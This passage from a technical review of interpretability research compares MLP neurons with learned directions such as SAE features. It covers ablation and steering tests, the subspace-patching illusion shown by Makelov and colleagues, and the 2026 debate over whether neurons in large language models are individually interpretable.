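The team calls a prompt "explained" if it passes the tests, but warns that the explanation is only partial. The interventions leave the attention blocks, the MLP neurons in all other layers and everything at earlier tokens intact. The six neurons for "an" can stand in for six layers, but the model has 26 others, and those probably determine that "essential" fits the sentence better than "orange". The tests also don't show how the neurons became active. Even when a prompt meets the twelve-layer requirement, the community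 may not account for the MLP neurons in 20 layers.

The communities also mostly explain simple behaviours. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, classified 5,281 of them. Completing common phrases, such as "each other", and suppressing particular words together accounted for 62% of the communities and 51% of the prompts they covered. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, accounted for about 3% of the prompts. The team treats these labels as illustrations because an automatic label may be wrong or too broad.

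The 10.3% figure is not an upper limit. The method misses communities that work across several tokens, and each run of the clustering algorithm assigns a neuron to only one group. Some behaviours may also have been too rare in the 10 million prompts for their neurons to show up together.

### Interventions on directions

For directions, much of the evidence comes from amplifying them and looking at what the model then writes. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* does this with SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. An explainer model saw which tokens became more likely when the researchers amplified a feature on 10 prompts, and wrote a short explanation z, such as "numbers". Gemma then continued 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, with and without the amplification, and a scorer model estimated how likely the explanation was in view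 of each continuation. The intervention score is

S = mean[log p(z | amplified text)] − mean[log p(z | ordinary text)].

If the scorer gives "numbers" a probability of 1% after ordinary text and 3% after amplified text, S is log 3, or about 1.1.

Steering a model hard enough along almost any direction has an effect that is easy to describe, because the model ends up writing the same few words every time. The researchers therefore adjusted the strength for each feature until the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention reached a set value. Under this matching, trained SAE features had more explainable effects than random directions, and the gap was larger for stronger interventions.

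For Marshall and Kirchner's proposal, these results suggest that a random projection's effect on the output would be hard to describe, even though the projection may get a good explanation score because of the texts that activate it. The comparison is not exact, because the random directions here were in the residual stream rather than among MLP neurons.

Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with scores based on activating texts. One feature made Gemma write words about reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description.

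Amplifying a feature cannot show that it was responsible for something the model wrote without amplification. Amplifying a "numbers" feature can make a model write numbers, but the model may normally produce them through a different mechanism.

### Changing an output through an unused pathway

The same problem can arise even when researchers use only activations that the model produces itself. In subspace patching, for example, they copy the part of an activation vector along a chosen direction from one input to another, as Feucht and colleagues did with months. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output can change as expected even if the direction doesn't carry the information.

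Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. It turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x) and computes the output as 2 × unit 2 + unit 3, which equals x. Unit 1 equals the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from unit 3.

Suppose we patch activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 3, but only along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which does not involve unit 3.

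| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 3, with unit 3 copied from input 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 3, patched along (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5. The patch along the mixed direction works because unit 1 makes the projection differ between the two inputs, and changing the projection then moves unit 2 away from 0. The network never uses this pathway without the patch. In a linear network this small, the distinction is somewhat artificial, since one can rotate the hidden layer so that the mixed direction becomes the working unit. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

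Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the smallest GPT-2. Given a sentence about Mary and John that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little to this. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this block and one in the residual stream, then patched each direction between sentences with the two names in opposite order. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

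| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP block removed almost half of the preference, but patching the whole block, including that direction, removed none. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that this happens because the block contains two signals that normally cancel. Their results suggest that, if so, nearly every MLP block between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair.

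MLP blocks are prone to this illusion because they have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per block and a 768-dimensional stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the space of neuron activations have no effect on anything later. The check in the table therefore tests whether a direction still works without the part of it that lies in those dimensions. If it doesn't, the patch has probably activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

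The residual stream is less prone to the illusion, which is some reassurance about the subspaces that Feucht and colleagues found there. They also confirmed their result by ablating neurons, and the 28 addition neurons accounted for most of the block's effect.

Random projections of MLP neurons have a related weakness. Each block of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 MLP neurons, but the residual stream they write to has 1,600 dimensions. On average, then, at least three quarters of a random direction's squared length lies in dimensions that cannot affect the MLP's output. An explanation of such a projection may largely describe activity that never reaches later layers.

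### Limits that neurons and directions share

All the ablation results depend on what replaces the missing activation. If a neuron's activation is 10 on every prompt, replacing it with its average changes nothing, while replacing it with 0 may make the output much worse. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the output depends on the neuron at all, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on how the neuron's activation varies. Arora and colleagues mostly used the mean. Their agreement circuits explain why the model predicts "is" rather than "are", but not why it predicts a verb, since the averages preserve whatever all the sentences have in common. The community study used zero, which can give a layer activations it never has in normal use. Its results also depend on the always-on neurons that the team kept.

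Redundancy can hide a direction's importance as easily as a neuron's. Makelov and colleagues point to evidence that later parts of a model, even normally inactive ones, can compensate for a missing earlier part. Ablating a neuron or direction then has little effect, even though it contributed to the output in the intact model. Ablating a group together helps only if the group includes the parts that would compensate.

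Unlike neuron circuits, circuits built from SAE features leave a reconstruction error, because they account for the SAE's reconstruction of an activation vector and not for the vector itself. In their comparison with neurons, Arora and colleagues followed the usual practice and let an SAE circuit include this error as a single unit if it contributed enough. This makes SAE circuits look smaller and easier to interpret than they are, because the error is a whole vector with no explanation.

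However, neurons give a short explanation only if a few of them account for most of the output. The community study left out the last two layers of Llama-3.1-8B because their attributions seemed less sparse, even on single prompts. On about 90% of prompts, no community passed the tests, and the tests cannot show whether the method missed the right neurons or the model spreads the computation over too many of them.

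### The case for studying neurons directly

In two publications, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that the field gave up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the best-known evidence for superposition, a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit appeared to spread a feature for cars across neurons for dogs to save space. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit, now says that no later part of the network uses this combination of neurons. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

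Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out step by step. A neuron that first detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

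*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a model used the descriptions to simulate strong activations. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

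The simulation result is the most relevant to explaining outputs because it tests a verbal description by its effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations account for most of a neuron's influence, whereas Oikarinen and Weng found that the top 10% of images accounted for only 31% of a neuron's effect in ResNet-50. The two networks are very different, so the share may vary between models.

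*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applies the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also notes that Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, out of their pruning. With that expert's neurons counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. A full account of one prediction would therefore have to include a great many neurons, though any single one may still be easy to understand.

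testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that how interpretable neurons look depends on the prompts. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried, and good results on ordinary text may not carry over to those.

Anthropic's 2023 case for distributed features rests on superposition. More recent scores still favour learned directions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the median fuzzing score in Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.55 for the most active neurons and 0.8 for SAE features, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned explanations. These scores weight weak and strong activations equally, and the explanations came from a single pass by Llama 3.1 70B instead of from agents that could run experiments. These choices may account for much of the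 disagreement with Tigges and colleagues.

A feature can also be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The neuron for "John" is used for two unrelated topics, but it contributes the same word each time.

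Whether neurons or directions work better may depend on the purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that the output directions of single neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods do. They also report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
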